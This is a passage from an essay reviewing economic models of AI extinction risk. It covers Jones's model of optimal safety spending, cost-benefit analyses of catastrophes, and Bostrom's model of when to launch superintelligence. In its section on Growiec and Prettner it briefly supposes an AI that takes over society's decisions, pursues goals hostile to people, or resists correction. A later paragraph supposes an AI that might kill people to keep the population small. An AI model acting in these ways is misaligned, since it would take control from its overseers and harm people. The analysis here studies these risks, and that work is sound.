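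Jones deals with this uncertainty by running the model 10 million times. He draws the risk from 0 to 2 percent, the removable fraction from 0 to 1, and ξ from 0 to 0.99, with every value in a range equally likely. He also varies the value of life and the time until the risk arrives. The best share averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in 33.1 percent of the draws, at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent, and between zero and 1 percent in only 1.8 percent. With modest altruism the average rises to 18.4 percent. If the risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average is 20.7 percent and zero is best in only 12.8 percent of the draws.

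Counting the full cost changes these results a lot. In a rough calculation with the same ranges, spending nothing is then best in about 85 percent of draws when the risk is at most 2 percent, and in about half when it can reach 10 percent.

The ranges are assumptions too. Drawing ξ evenly from 0 to 0.99 assumes that spending a year's GDP has about an even chance of removing at least half of the removable risk. A planner who doesn't know which draw is correct also shouldn't spend the average over the draws, for reasons covered in the discussion of disagreement about the risk.

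### What society spends now

Current spending is small by any of these standards, though there are no good figures for it. In a post on a forum for effective altruists, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) puts global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. The post doesn't give a source or specify whether the figure includes the safety teams inside AI companies. It also equates 8 percent of US GDP with $1.5 trillion, when the correct amount is about $2.3 trillion. Jones listed the current level of spending among the open questions in his July slides.

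US GDP is about $31 trillion, so $100 million is around 0.0003 percent of it. Even if true spending were 30 times higher, it would still be only about 0.01 percent of GDP.

Lashkari puts total investment in AI at about 1 percent of US GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year, which is 3,000 times the estimate for safety. This comparison is crude, because one figure is for the world and the other for the United States, and not every dollar invested in AI makes it more capable. He also puts US spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

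Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Growiec and Prettner use a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)* and reach a similar view. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large safety spending, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop the technology at all.

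Whether the mismatch of units undermines Jones's remark depends on what the next dollar would achieve, rather than a year's GDP. At $10 million per life, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States. A budget of $100 billion, which Jones calls straightforward to justify, is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.003 percentage points. His baseline assumptions imply a reduction of only about 0.001 points, so the early money would have to reduce the risk about two and a half times as much as he assumes.

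It seems quite possible that spending more on AI safety would be worth the cost. Researchers can do the most promising work first, and a field with a budget of $100 million has probably not run out of it. Doubling that budget would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 34 million. The case for spending more than now is therefore considerably stronger than the case for any particular percentage of GDP, but it also depends on a judgement about how effective the spending would be.

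### What people pay to avoid extinction

One way to check the value of life is to look at what governments already spend on another extinction risk, as Chevalier (2025) does with asteroids in *Existential AI risk*. In 2022, NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city. Chevalier generously estimates that planetary defence cost the US a total of $3 billion over the relevant decade. She guesses that this spending halved the risk of an asteroid wiping out the US population, a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years.

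Across 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected deaths avoided, at roughly $0.75 million each. The corresponding figure in Jones's calculation is $7.5 million. If the lower figure were right, willingness to pay would fall from 60 to 6 percent of a year's income, and the optimal spending would be zero even under Jones's original rule.

But low spending on asteroids is weak evidence that people care little about extinction. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60 percent of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, and 9 percent thought NASA shouldn't do it. The public may find such small probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier's estimate also depends on her guess that the spending halved the risk, and on the assumption that each dollar reduced it by the same amount. She herself calls it "incontrovertible" that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk.

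Chevalier's more worrying explanation is that no country can keep the benefits to itself. A country that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first, but deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. By her calculation, Europe spends about half as much per person on planetary defence as the United States, and other countries spend hardly anything. In Jones's model, one representative person pays for safety and receives all the benefit, whereas a government would bear the whole cost of its safety research while most of the people it protected lived elsewhere. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI than for asteroids, since AI also brings large and immediate profits. If rich countries paid for AI safety research, others could rely on it without contributing. If rich countries restrained their own AI development instead, others might take more risk.

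### Can money buy safety on this scale?

The values of φ and ξ, the two numbers that matter most, are not based on measurements. Jones is fairly open about this. In his slides, he asks what evidence there is on the effectiveness of safety spending and leaves the question unanswered. He defends his results by trying a wide range of values and finding that the best amount to spend is still large in most cases. The simulations with the full cost show that this defence is much stronger for risks of 5 or 10 percent than for 1 percent.

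The shape of the risk function is also a guess. The function assumes that each additional dollar removes a little more risk, no matter how quickly the money arrives. But moving from $100 million a year to 1 percent of US GDP would expand the field about 3,000-fold. The researchers this money would fund don't exist yet, and training them takes years. In Jones's table, the recommended annual spending is slightly higher for a danger five years away than for one ten years away. If the field can only grow slowly, though, less of the money might be used well with the shorter deadline.

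Spending could even do harm. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* would be "very concerned" if an institution spent $100 billion a year on AI risk, because many people in the field already accuse each other of making the danger worse with badly planned projects. This is an opinion, and the commenter grants that much would depend on who made the decisions. Jones's function rules out such harm, since δ(x) can only fall as x rises.

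A low ξ captures some of this, because a year's GDP achieves little if most of the money is wasted. But lowering ξ makes the first dollar less effective as well as the last, which is why the model's optimal spending so often drops straight to zero. A field that can't absorb large sums probably has good returns on the first few billion dollars and poor returns after that. The best policy would then be to raise spending quickly to what the field can use, and after that only as fast as it can train people. For some years, spending would be well above zero but well below 8 percent of GDP.

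Another commenter on the post, Midtermist12, objects that the money could be used elsewhere. Charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, the commenter notes, save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, about 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist replies, correctly, that Jones follows the usual method of government cost-benefit analysis, which counts only American lives. Jones compares safety with the consumption Americans would otherwise enjoy, so his result can show that safety is worth more than that consumption, but not that it is the best use of the money.

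### Paying for safety without slowing AI

In Jones's model, AI advances at the same speed however much people spend on safety, so the only cost of safety spending is lost consumption. The model leaves out any delay to medical progress or economic growth that such spending might cause.

Lashkari doubts that safety spending and AI progress are separate, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI is developed. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard the paper presented, goes further in *I think we will be ok*. He claims that the only way we currently know to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. He doesn't expect this to happen, because AI is too economically valuable.

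If Gans is right about the method, people gain safety by giving up growth, and the calculation returns to the trade-off between growth and survival in Jones's earlier models. The loss could be much larger than a few percent of consumption, or smaller if most of the danger comes from a small part of AI research. Gans's claim seems too strong, though, since it leaves no role for research that makes AI safer at a given level of capability. Such research would still slow AI somewhat, even if nobody intended it, because it needs many of the same researchers and chips as capability work.

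Jones doesn't build any of this into the model, but at the end of his August slides he asks whether the best strategy might be to slow down while investing in safety research, or to concentrate on narrower AI, for example for medical research. He also suggests taxing the chips used for AI, which would make capability more expensive, and spending the revenue on safety research.

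## Budgeting for several catastrophes at once

Jones weighs AI safety against ordinary consumption, but a government could also spend the money on preventing pandemics or nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cover all three dangers in one cost-benefit analysis for the United States. They argue that the country should spend far more on preventing them, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

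### The cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risks for the next century mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one over the century is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or 17 percent. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85 percent per decade. AI's share is about 1 percent per decade, the same as Jones's baseline. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe of this size would kill more than half of them, and an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one in the next ten years.

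They then price a set of measures over those ten years.

| Measures | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment | $176 billion |
| A national network that checks wastewater for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| A larger budget for enforcing the ban on biological weapons | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing nuclear risk, for example by taking missiles off hair-trigger alert | up to $10 billion |
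| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |

The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that the whole set lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so their share of the benefit is $517 billion, which is more than the $400 billion cost.

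Most of these choices are cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points a better estimate. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The assumed risk reduction is the weak point, as it was for Jones. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This restates the assumption more than it supports it. The pandemic measures have better support, because disasters like Covid-19 happen about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures cost. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AI from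 past events.

AI gets only about 3 percent of the money, though it accounts for more than half of the assumed risk. A set of measures can pass the test as a whole even if some of them would fail on their own, so the AI spending needs a separate check. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion for AI is worth spending if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or roughly one part in 700 of the assumed AI risk. In Jones's baseline, however, $10 billion achieves less than a tenth of that reduction.

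### How much more concern for the future would justify

Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often make a different argument for preventing catastrophes. They argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from living happy lives, so even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this. They instead want governments to fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and they ask longtermists to commit to that policy and not push for more.

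They claim that a policy based on the ordinary test would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, so little would be lost. One reason is that the best measures against extinction, including AI safety research, already pass the test. Another is that each measure against a danger reduces the benefit of other measures against it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10 percent chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of spread, and early detection would halve the chance that spread leads to catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

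This is plausible where cheap measures work well. It is less convincing for AI if Gans is right about the need to slow it down. Shulman and Thornley themselves list slowing dangerous technologies among the policies that could heavily burden people alive today. If AI does need to be slowed, the most important measures could fail the ordinary test.

The longtermist case could still justify some extra spending, mainly on refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few people alive today, so they do badly on the ordinary cost-benefit test. But people may be willing to pay for them out of moral concern, and Shulman and Thornley want governments to count this altruistic willingness to pay. One precedent is that the US Department of Justice has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those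 who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could raise that sum by persuading people, but the government should not spend more than people are willing to give.

### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that funding every project that passes a cost-benefit test can be a mistake when the projects are large.

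In the simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen at a future date unless people prevent them. Each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both today and at the future date. The curvature of utility, γ, is 2, so utility in each period is −1/c, where c is consumption, and total utility closer to zero is better.

| Disasters prevented | Consumption today | Future consumption | Total utility |
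|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People would pay up to 40 percent of their consumption to prevent either disaster while the other still threatened, so each project is worth its cost when considered alone. Yet the best choice is to prevent only one. After paying 40 percent to prevent the first, people would give up at most a third of what was left to prevent the second, which costs 35 percent. They have less to spend, so each further sacrifice hurts more. Preventing the first disaster also leaves the future less poor, so they have less need to prevent the second.

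By the same logic, willingness to pay to prevent one disaster depends on background risk, the other dangers that remain. People would pay 33 percent to prevent a disaster if it were the only one. The threat of a second disaster raises this to 40 percent, because the second would leave them poorer and make any consumption they could save more valuable.

In the full model, catastrophes strike at random and can strike repeatedly, and each permanently reduces consumption. People would give up a fraction w of consumption forever to avert one of them, and averting it costs a fraction τ (tau). Martin and Pindyck convert both into utility, for γ above 1:

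B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1.

The planner should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + the sum of their Bs) / (the product of their (1 + K)s).

Benefits add because each catastrophe contributes its own expected harm, which depends on how often it occurs and how much damage it does. Costs multiply because each project takes a share of what remains after the others. A further project is therefore worth adding only if its B/K is greater than 1 plus the sum of the Bs of the projects already in the set. This threshold is 1 for a project considered alone and rises with each catastrophe averted.

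The results can be strange, as an example with three catastrophes shows. Averting catastrophe 1 costs a third of consumption, and people would pay half. Averting catastrophe 2 or 3 costs a fifth each, and people would pay three eighths for either. With γ = 2, B is 1 and K is 0.5 for the first catastrophe, and B is 0.6 and K is 0.25 for each of the others.

| Catastrophes averted | Value of the rule |
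|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 1 only | 1.33 |
| 2 only, or 3 only | 1.28 |
| 1 and one of the others | 1.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.41 |
| All three | 1.37 |

If the planner could avert only one catastrophe, she should choose catastrophe 1. But the best set of catastrophes to avert leaves it out, even though people would pay far more to avert it than it would cost. A planner who started with the best single project and kept adding the next best would never find this set, so she has to compare all the combinations.

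Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real threats, using what they call rough numbers. With γ = 2, people would pay 4.8 percent of consumption to avert a climate catastrophe, against a cost of 4 percent, but the best set of threats to avert excludes it. Averting a major pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms already raises the hurdle to about 1.45, above climate's B/K of about 1.2. With γ = 4, the best set includes climate and leaves out bioterrorism and storms. AI isn't among the seven threats, and they leave out nuclear war because they consider it much less likely.

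With log utility, the planner can judge each project by itself. The interaction between projects also hardly matters for small budgets. The $646 billion benefit in Shulman and Thornley's calculation is about 2 percent of one year's US GDP, and a far smaller share of all future consumption, so it barely raises how valuable other projects must be to be worthwhile. But a country that gave up 8 or 16 percent of GDP every year for AI safety would have to reconsider its other projects.

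### Catastrophes that kill

The 2015 model mostly treats a catastrophe as a loss of consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) adds catastrophes, such as pandemics, that kill some people and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. It sets the value of a statistical life at seven times lifetime consumption. With γ = 2, one death is then as bad as an 87.5 percent cut in one person's consumption. At this setting, a pandemic that kills 5 percent of the population is as bad as a 26 percent cut in everyone's consumption.

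In the lower-risk case, a pandemic occurs every 50 years on average, with an average death rate of about 4 percent. With γ = 3, people would give up about 10 percent of consumption forever to end this threat, and about 23 percent to end the threat of severe economic slumps. Each amount depends on the other threat. The background risk of slumps accounts for about 40 percent of what people would pay to end pandemics. People would pay less to end both threats than the two amounts combined.

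The 2015 rule no longer works here because deaths divide the population into two groups with different levels of consumption in the model. The planner has to calculate welfare separately for averting neither threat, only the first, only the second, or both.

### When one of the catastrophes is extinction

Neither model extends easily to extinction. The 2015 model can't treat extinction as a loss of all consumption, because when γ is 1 or more, the utility of zero consumption is minus infinity, and people would then pay almost anything for the slightest reduction in risk. The 2020 model avoids this by using the value of a statistical life, but Martin and Pindyck warn that this value overstates what society would pay to save very large numbers of people. Applied to every American, it gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US GDP over the next 40 years. This problem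 affects Shulman and Thornley less, since their measures change each person's risk by only a small fraction of a percentage point.

The models also differ in how other dangers affect the value of preventing extinction. Suppose γ is 2 and a slump halves consumption. In the 2020 model, the utility lost in each death doubles. In Jones's model, where death has a utility of zero, the loss falls from 6 to 5 because a poorer life is worth less. Jones's model is better suited to extinction, because the 2020 model assigns utility to the dead partly on the grounds that others inherit their wealth, and extinction leaves no heirs. So the finding that slumps make people pay more to avert a deadly pandemic may not carry over to extinction.

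Extinction risks also interact differently from losses of consumption. If two independent dangers each have a 50 percent chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving both is 25 percent. Removing one danger raises this to 50 percent, and removing the other then raises it to 100 percent. The second project is worth twice as much as the first because the people it saves no longer risk dying from the other danger. This effect is small when the risks are small. With Ord's figures, eliminating the pandemic risk would make eliminating the AI risk only about 3 percent more valuable. Lasting background risk also reduces the value of the future, as the next section explains. Costs still interact as before, since every project draws on the same income.

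Shulman and Thornley's test gives extinction no special weight. It counts American deaths, so a catastrophe that killed all 9 billion people would be only 1.8 times as bad as one that killed 5 billion. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than that would move money from nuclear risk towards AI and pandemics. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent, but the chance that one permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1 percent.

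### When AI changes the other risks

All of this treats the dangers as independent, but AI could increase or reduce the others. Shulman and Thornley recommend keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, so part of the nuclear risk may be AI risk. AI might also help people detect new diseases and develop vaccines.

When a policy reduces several risks together, Martin and Pindyck treat the parts it removes as a single catastrophe with a single cost. Their rule also covers "bonanzas", projects that raise the chance of good events, so a planner could in principle compare AI capability and AI safety in the same calculation. But if a capability project brings growth and adds to several risks, the calculation would have to include all of those effects, and nobody has estimated them.

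By Ord's figures, the risk from pandemics and nuclear war over the century is about 8 percent without AI. If AI halved both risks, the total would still be about 14 percent, because AI adds a 10 percent risk of its own. In that case, AI would lower the total only if its own risk were below about 4 percent. If AI instead doubled the pandemic risk to 6 percent, the total would be about 20 percent, and halving the pandemic risk would remove twice as much risk as it would at 3 percent. Some of the best spending on AI safety might then go to vaccines and wastewater monitoring.

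## Discounting and the value of future people

Shulman and Thornley want governments to judge catastrophe prevention mainly by what it does for people alive today. A planner who also counts later generations sees a much larger loss if humanity dies out, so she will often accept less risk from AI. But in one of Jones's examples, giving the future more weight raises the extinction risk she would accept from 30 percent to 91 percent.

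### Infinite wealth as a head start

Suppose that AI makes everyone infinitely rich on the day of its adoption but doesn't lengthen anyone's life. For γ above 1, the risk cutoff is then

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r),

where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g₀ is growth without AI, and r is the effective discount rate, adjusted for births and deaths as before.

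The first fraction is the share of the highest possible utility that people still lack today, and the second is the discounted share of this gap that ordinary growth would leave open. With γ = 2, v = 6, and g₀ and r both at 2 percent, the fractions are one seventh and one half, which gives the earlier cutoff of 7.1 percent. Lowering r to 0.55 percent leaves the first fraction unchanged but reduces the second to about 0.22 and the cutoff to 3.1 percent. The cutoff approaches zero as r approaches zero.

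A planner who cares about the distant future gains little from a singularity, because ordinary growth eventually gives people nearly the same utility. At 2 percent growth a year, consumption is about 7 times today's after a century and 55 times after two. With γ = 2, the utility gap between ordinary and infinite wealth shrinks to 14 percent of its present size after one century and 2 percent after two. Infinite wealth therefore adds little after 200 years, whereas extinction still removes the full value of every later year.

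The result depends on the ethical choice of a discount rate and on the empirical premise that growth continues without AI. If growth stopped, g₀ would be zero and the second fraction would be 1 at any discount rate. The planner would then accept a risk of one seventh, or 14 percent, however much she cared about the future.

### Longer lives turn the result around

If this AI also cuts mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, less discounting raises the cutoff instead of lowering it. In Jones's figures below, r is measured before AI changes anything.

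| Curvature | Same mortality, r = 2% | Same mortality, r = 0.55% | Mortality halved, r = 2% | Mortality halved, r = 0.55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| γ = 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| γ = 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

Halving the death rate lowers r by half a percentage point. This cuts an r of 2 percent by only a quarter, but it cuts an r of 0.55 percent by ten elevenths, to 0.05 percent. In the second case, the present value of a steady flow of utility rises from 182 years' worth to 2,000. The planner could then lose ten elevenths of that value and be no worse off than before, which accounts for nearly all of the 91 percent.

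Very little of this value goes to anyone alive today, so the planner accepts the risk mostly for the sake of future people. With r at 0.05 percent, about 90 percent of the value arrives more than 200 years after adoption. After 1,000 years there are about 150 times as many people as there would have been without AI, because Jones holds the birth rate constant.

Now suppose that people have fewer children when they live longer, so that the birth rate also falls by half a point. Population and r are then the same as they would be without the longer lives, and the cutoff returns to 3.1 percent. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, so she values one person who lives for 200 years the same as two who live for 100 years each, one after the other. She values longer lives only if they increase the number of people alive at the same time.

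Jones argues that a high cutoff doesn't require permanent population growth, and gives an example without it. The same number of people are born each year, each life has a fixed length, and the planner doesn't discount. Doubling life expectancy doubles the population once, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent to achieve it. But 50 percent is well below 91 percent, and the example still has a larger population. If births also halved, the population would stay the same size and the planner would accept no risk.

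People who care only about their own lives can reach the same 50 percent. If they value every year equally, they would trade 100 expected years for an even chance of 200. More patience can't raise this figure, since a person's own r can't fall below their death rate of 1 percent. Jones gets r down to 0.55 percent only by counting births. Raising the figure from 50 to 91 percent therefore requires the ethical premise that creating additional people is as good as keeping existing people alive for the same number of years, and the empirical premise that longer lives won't lower the birth rate for many centuries.

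### Accepting certain extinction

Jones's planner faces all the risk on the day she adopts the AI. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, adds catastrophes that come later. It starts from a tree of four uncertain events. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over society's main decisions with probability p₂. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing with probability p₃, and everyone dies at once. If its goals are good at first, there is still a probability p₄ that it is not corrigible, meaning that it resists correction when those goals turn out to be mistaken. Extinction then follows at a later date. Adding the two branches that end in extinction gives

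p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The best branch is "cornucopia", in which the AI takes over and its goals are good and stay good. Growiec and Prettner expect explosive growth only if AI runs the world, because human decision-makers would slow the economy down.

Two people can agree on p(doom) and still disagree about how much good to expect from AI. If all four probabilities are 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent and the chance of cornucopia is 6 percent. The chance of cornucopia rises to 65 percent, while p(doom) falls only to 15 percent, if AI is certain to arrive, takeover has a probability of 80 percent, and p₃ and p₄ are each 10 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, since Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities.

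The planner compares growth of 1.75 percent a year without a takeover to much faster growth with one. In the preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth to 30 percent. She would then accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28 percent (the paper once misprints this as 0.0028 percent). She would also accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years after the takeover.

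These two results are equivalent. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, welfare 196 years from now counts 0.28 percent as much as welfare today. Growth is so fast that utility is close to its upper limit almost from the start, so everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 percent of the total value of the future. Losing that part for certain is therefore as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now, though the percentage would differ at other discount rates.

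| Discount rate | Highest immediate risk accepted | Earliest certain extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.28% | 118 years |
| 3% | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 1% | 0.22% | 613 years |
| 0.2% | 0.08% | 3,567 years |

Without discounting, the planner would not accept certain extinction at any date, however late, because only an endless future would have infinite value. The planner accepts it only because of an ethical premise, that welfare matters less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3 percent, one life today counts as much as about 360 equally good lives in 196 years.

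She accepts less immediate risk as she discounts the future less, as in Jones's case without longer lives. The paper's text instead says that a more patient society would accept more immediate risk. This is true with log utility, where the highest risk she accepts rises from 34 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent to 88 percent at 0.2 percent. Log utility has no upper limit, so utility under ordinary growth never catches up with utility under faster growth.

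A cutoff of 0.28 percent is also far below Jones's, mainly because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on life. They set utility to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. That figure looks like yearly consumption in dollars, with subsistence set at one dollar. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million, compared with six years of consumption in Jones. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of about 16 percent, or certain extinction after about 63 years. The conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends on the value of a year of life. This is an empirical quantity, and the evidence from the value of a statistical life is much closer to Jones's figure.

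The comparison also omits the possibility that AI never takes over but still raises growth above 1.75 percent, which would make the gamble on a takeover less attractive.

Growiec and Prettner also ask what people in cornucopia would pay to avoid the risk altogether. They use log utility, which makes a year of life worth a more ordinary 11 years' consumption. To remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30 percent growth they would be only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. Growiec and Prettner base their case for much higher safety spending on figures like this one, which measure the value of removing the whole risk without accounting for what safety research can achieve.

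### Total or average welfare

The calculation above leaves out the size of the population. A planner who wants to maximise total welfare can include it by subtracting population growth, n, from the discount rate, ρ. If she cares only about average welfare at each date, she subtracts nothing. Intermediate views subtract νn, where ν (nu) lies between 0 and 1. A constant background hazard of extinction, λ, has the opposite effect and adds to the rate. The effective discount rate is therefore

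ρ − νn + λ.

The discount rate ρ and the weight ν depend on ethical views, at least when a planner chooses for other people. Population growth and the background hazard are matters of fact, although nobody knows what they will be over centuries.

If AI doesn't change population growth, the choice between total and average welfare hardly affects whether to use it. With population growth of 1 percent, moving from average to total welfare lowers the effective discount rate in the preferred case from 3 to 2 percent. The highest acceptable extinction risk falls only from 0.28 to 0.27 percent, because the additional people would exist with or without AI.

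The choice of discount rate matters more for a safety budget, where the planner weighs the future against consumption today. Lowering the rate from 3 to 2 percent makes a steady flow of utility worth 50 percent more, and so raises the value of any given reduction in risk by the same proportion. This is why a modest concern for future people raised the best level of spending so much in Jones's later model.

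A sufficiently powerful AI might also control the size of the population. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI maximising total welfare could create an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If it maximised average welfare instead, it would have an incentive to keep the population small, and might kill people to do so. Its designers would have to take a position in population ethics to judge whether its goals were good.

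### Counting only people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves out future people and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

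In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence either kills everyone immediately or keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If δ is the risk that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − δ) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when δ is below 97 percent.

This figure depends heavily on how much longer people would live and how they value the extra years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to only 60 years, the cutoff would be 33 percent. If it raised life expectancy to 1,400 years but people discounted future years at 3 percent, the cutoff would be 44 percent. Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year of life a little less than the one before. If that decline follows the curve he takes from health economics, and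 there is no discounting, the cutoff would still be about 93 percent.

Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk while people wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it, and s the rate at which the risk declines. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + s).

If the risk is already lower than this, people should launch at once. With his death rates, no discounting, and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, the launch risk is 19 percent. At that point, waiting another year would save about 2 percent of people from the AI, but about 2 percent would die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

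Older people would want to launch sooner. By the same formula, someone with 10 years left would accept a 48 percent risk, while someone with 60 years left would wait until the risk fell to 13 percent. Bostrom expects the sick and the poor to favour an earlier date too, so a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off should generally launch sooner.

In his more detailed models, he assumes that safety research progresses fastest soon after a highly capable system exists. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to develop AI quickly but pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

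### What a little concern for the future changes

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. The table below applies this idea to a case where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The last row is for a planner who cares only whether humanity survives, with a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year until launch and none afterwards.

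| What people care about | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Their own years of life | 9 years | 19% |
| Their own years, discounted at 3% | 11 years | 15% |
| Their own years, less a 10% sacrifice for later generations | 20 years | 6% |
| Only humanity's survival | 38 years | 1% |

A 10 percent sacrifice removes two thirds of the risk that the selfish policy would accept, because waiting somewhat longer than the selfish optimum harms people little at first, while the risk keeps falling. If the risk started at 10 percent, selfish people would launch at once, but the planner in the last row would still wait 22 years.

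The same conflict appears in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which compares the risk from AI with the background risk of waiting. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

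Critics of Bostrom's paper mostly attack its ethical premise. Jan Kulveit argues that people care about more than their own years of life, such as their children's survival. Others compare the premise to indifference about killing people for one's own benefit. Bostrom replies that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" and regards it as one part of a more complicated ethical view. He accepts that concern for children favours a later launch, but points out that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He also doubts that governments give much weight to distant generations. One critic responds that nuclear waste policy covers hundreds of years.

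The objection from children seems right, though limited. People can care about the future without believing that a planner should add up the welfare of everyone who might ever live, and the table shows that a little concern for the future is enough to change the answer.

Other commenters dispute the facts. Several think that biotechnology could greatly extend lives without superintelligence, in which case people would lose much less by refusing superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would justify a longer wait, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Another worry is that AI could leave most people in permanent servitude, which may be worse than death. If those lives lasted as long as the good lives and were as bad as the good lives are good, each percentage point of servitude risk would lower the acceptable extinction risk by two points. A further objection is that the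 extra years may not go to everyone, and an average of 1,400 years doesn't show how they would be distributed.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom favours reaching advanced AI quickly in many cases, but he also recommends a pause before deployment and warns that his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. The 97 percent figure depends on his ethical premise and on his forecast that superintelligence, and nothing else, would let almost everyone live for many centuries.

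### If the future is short anyway

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges people who give distant generations full weight. They often believe that humanity faces high risks and that preventing extinction is enormously valuable because the future could be very long. Thorstad objects that a long future is unlikely if the risks stay high.

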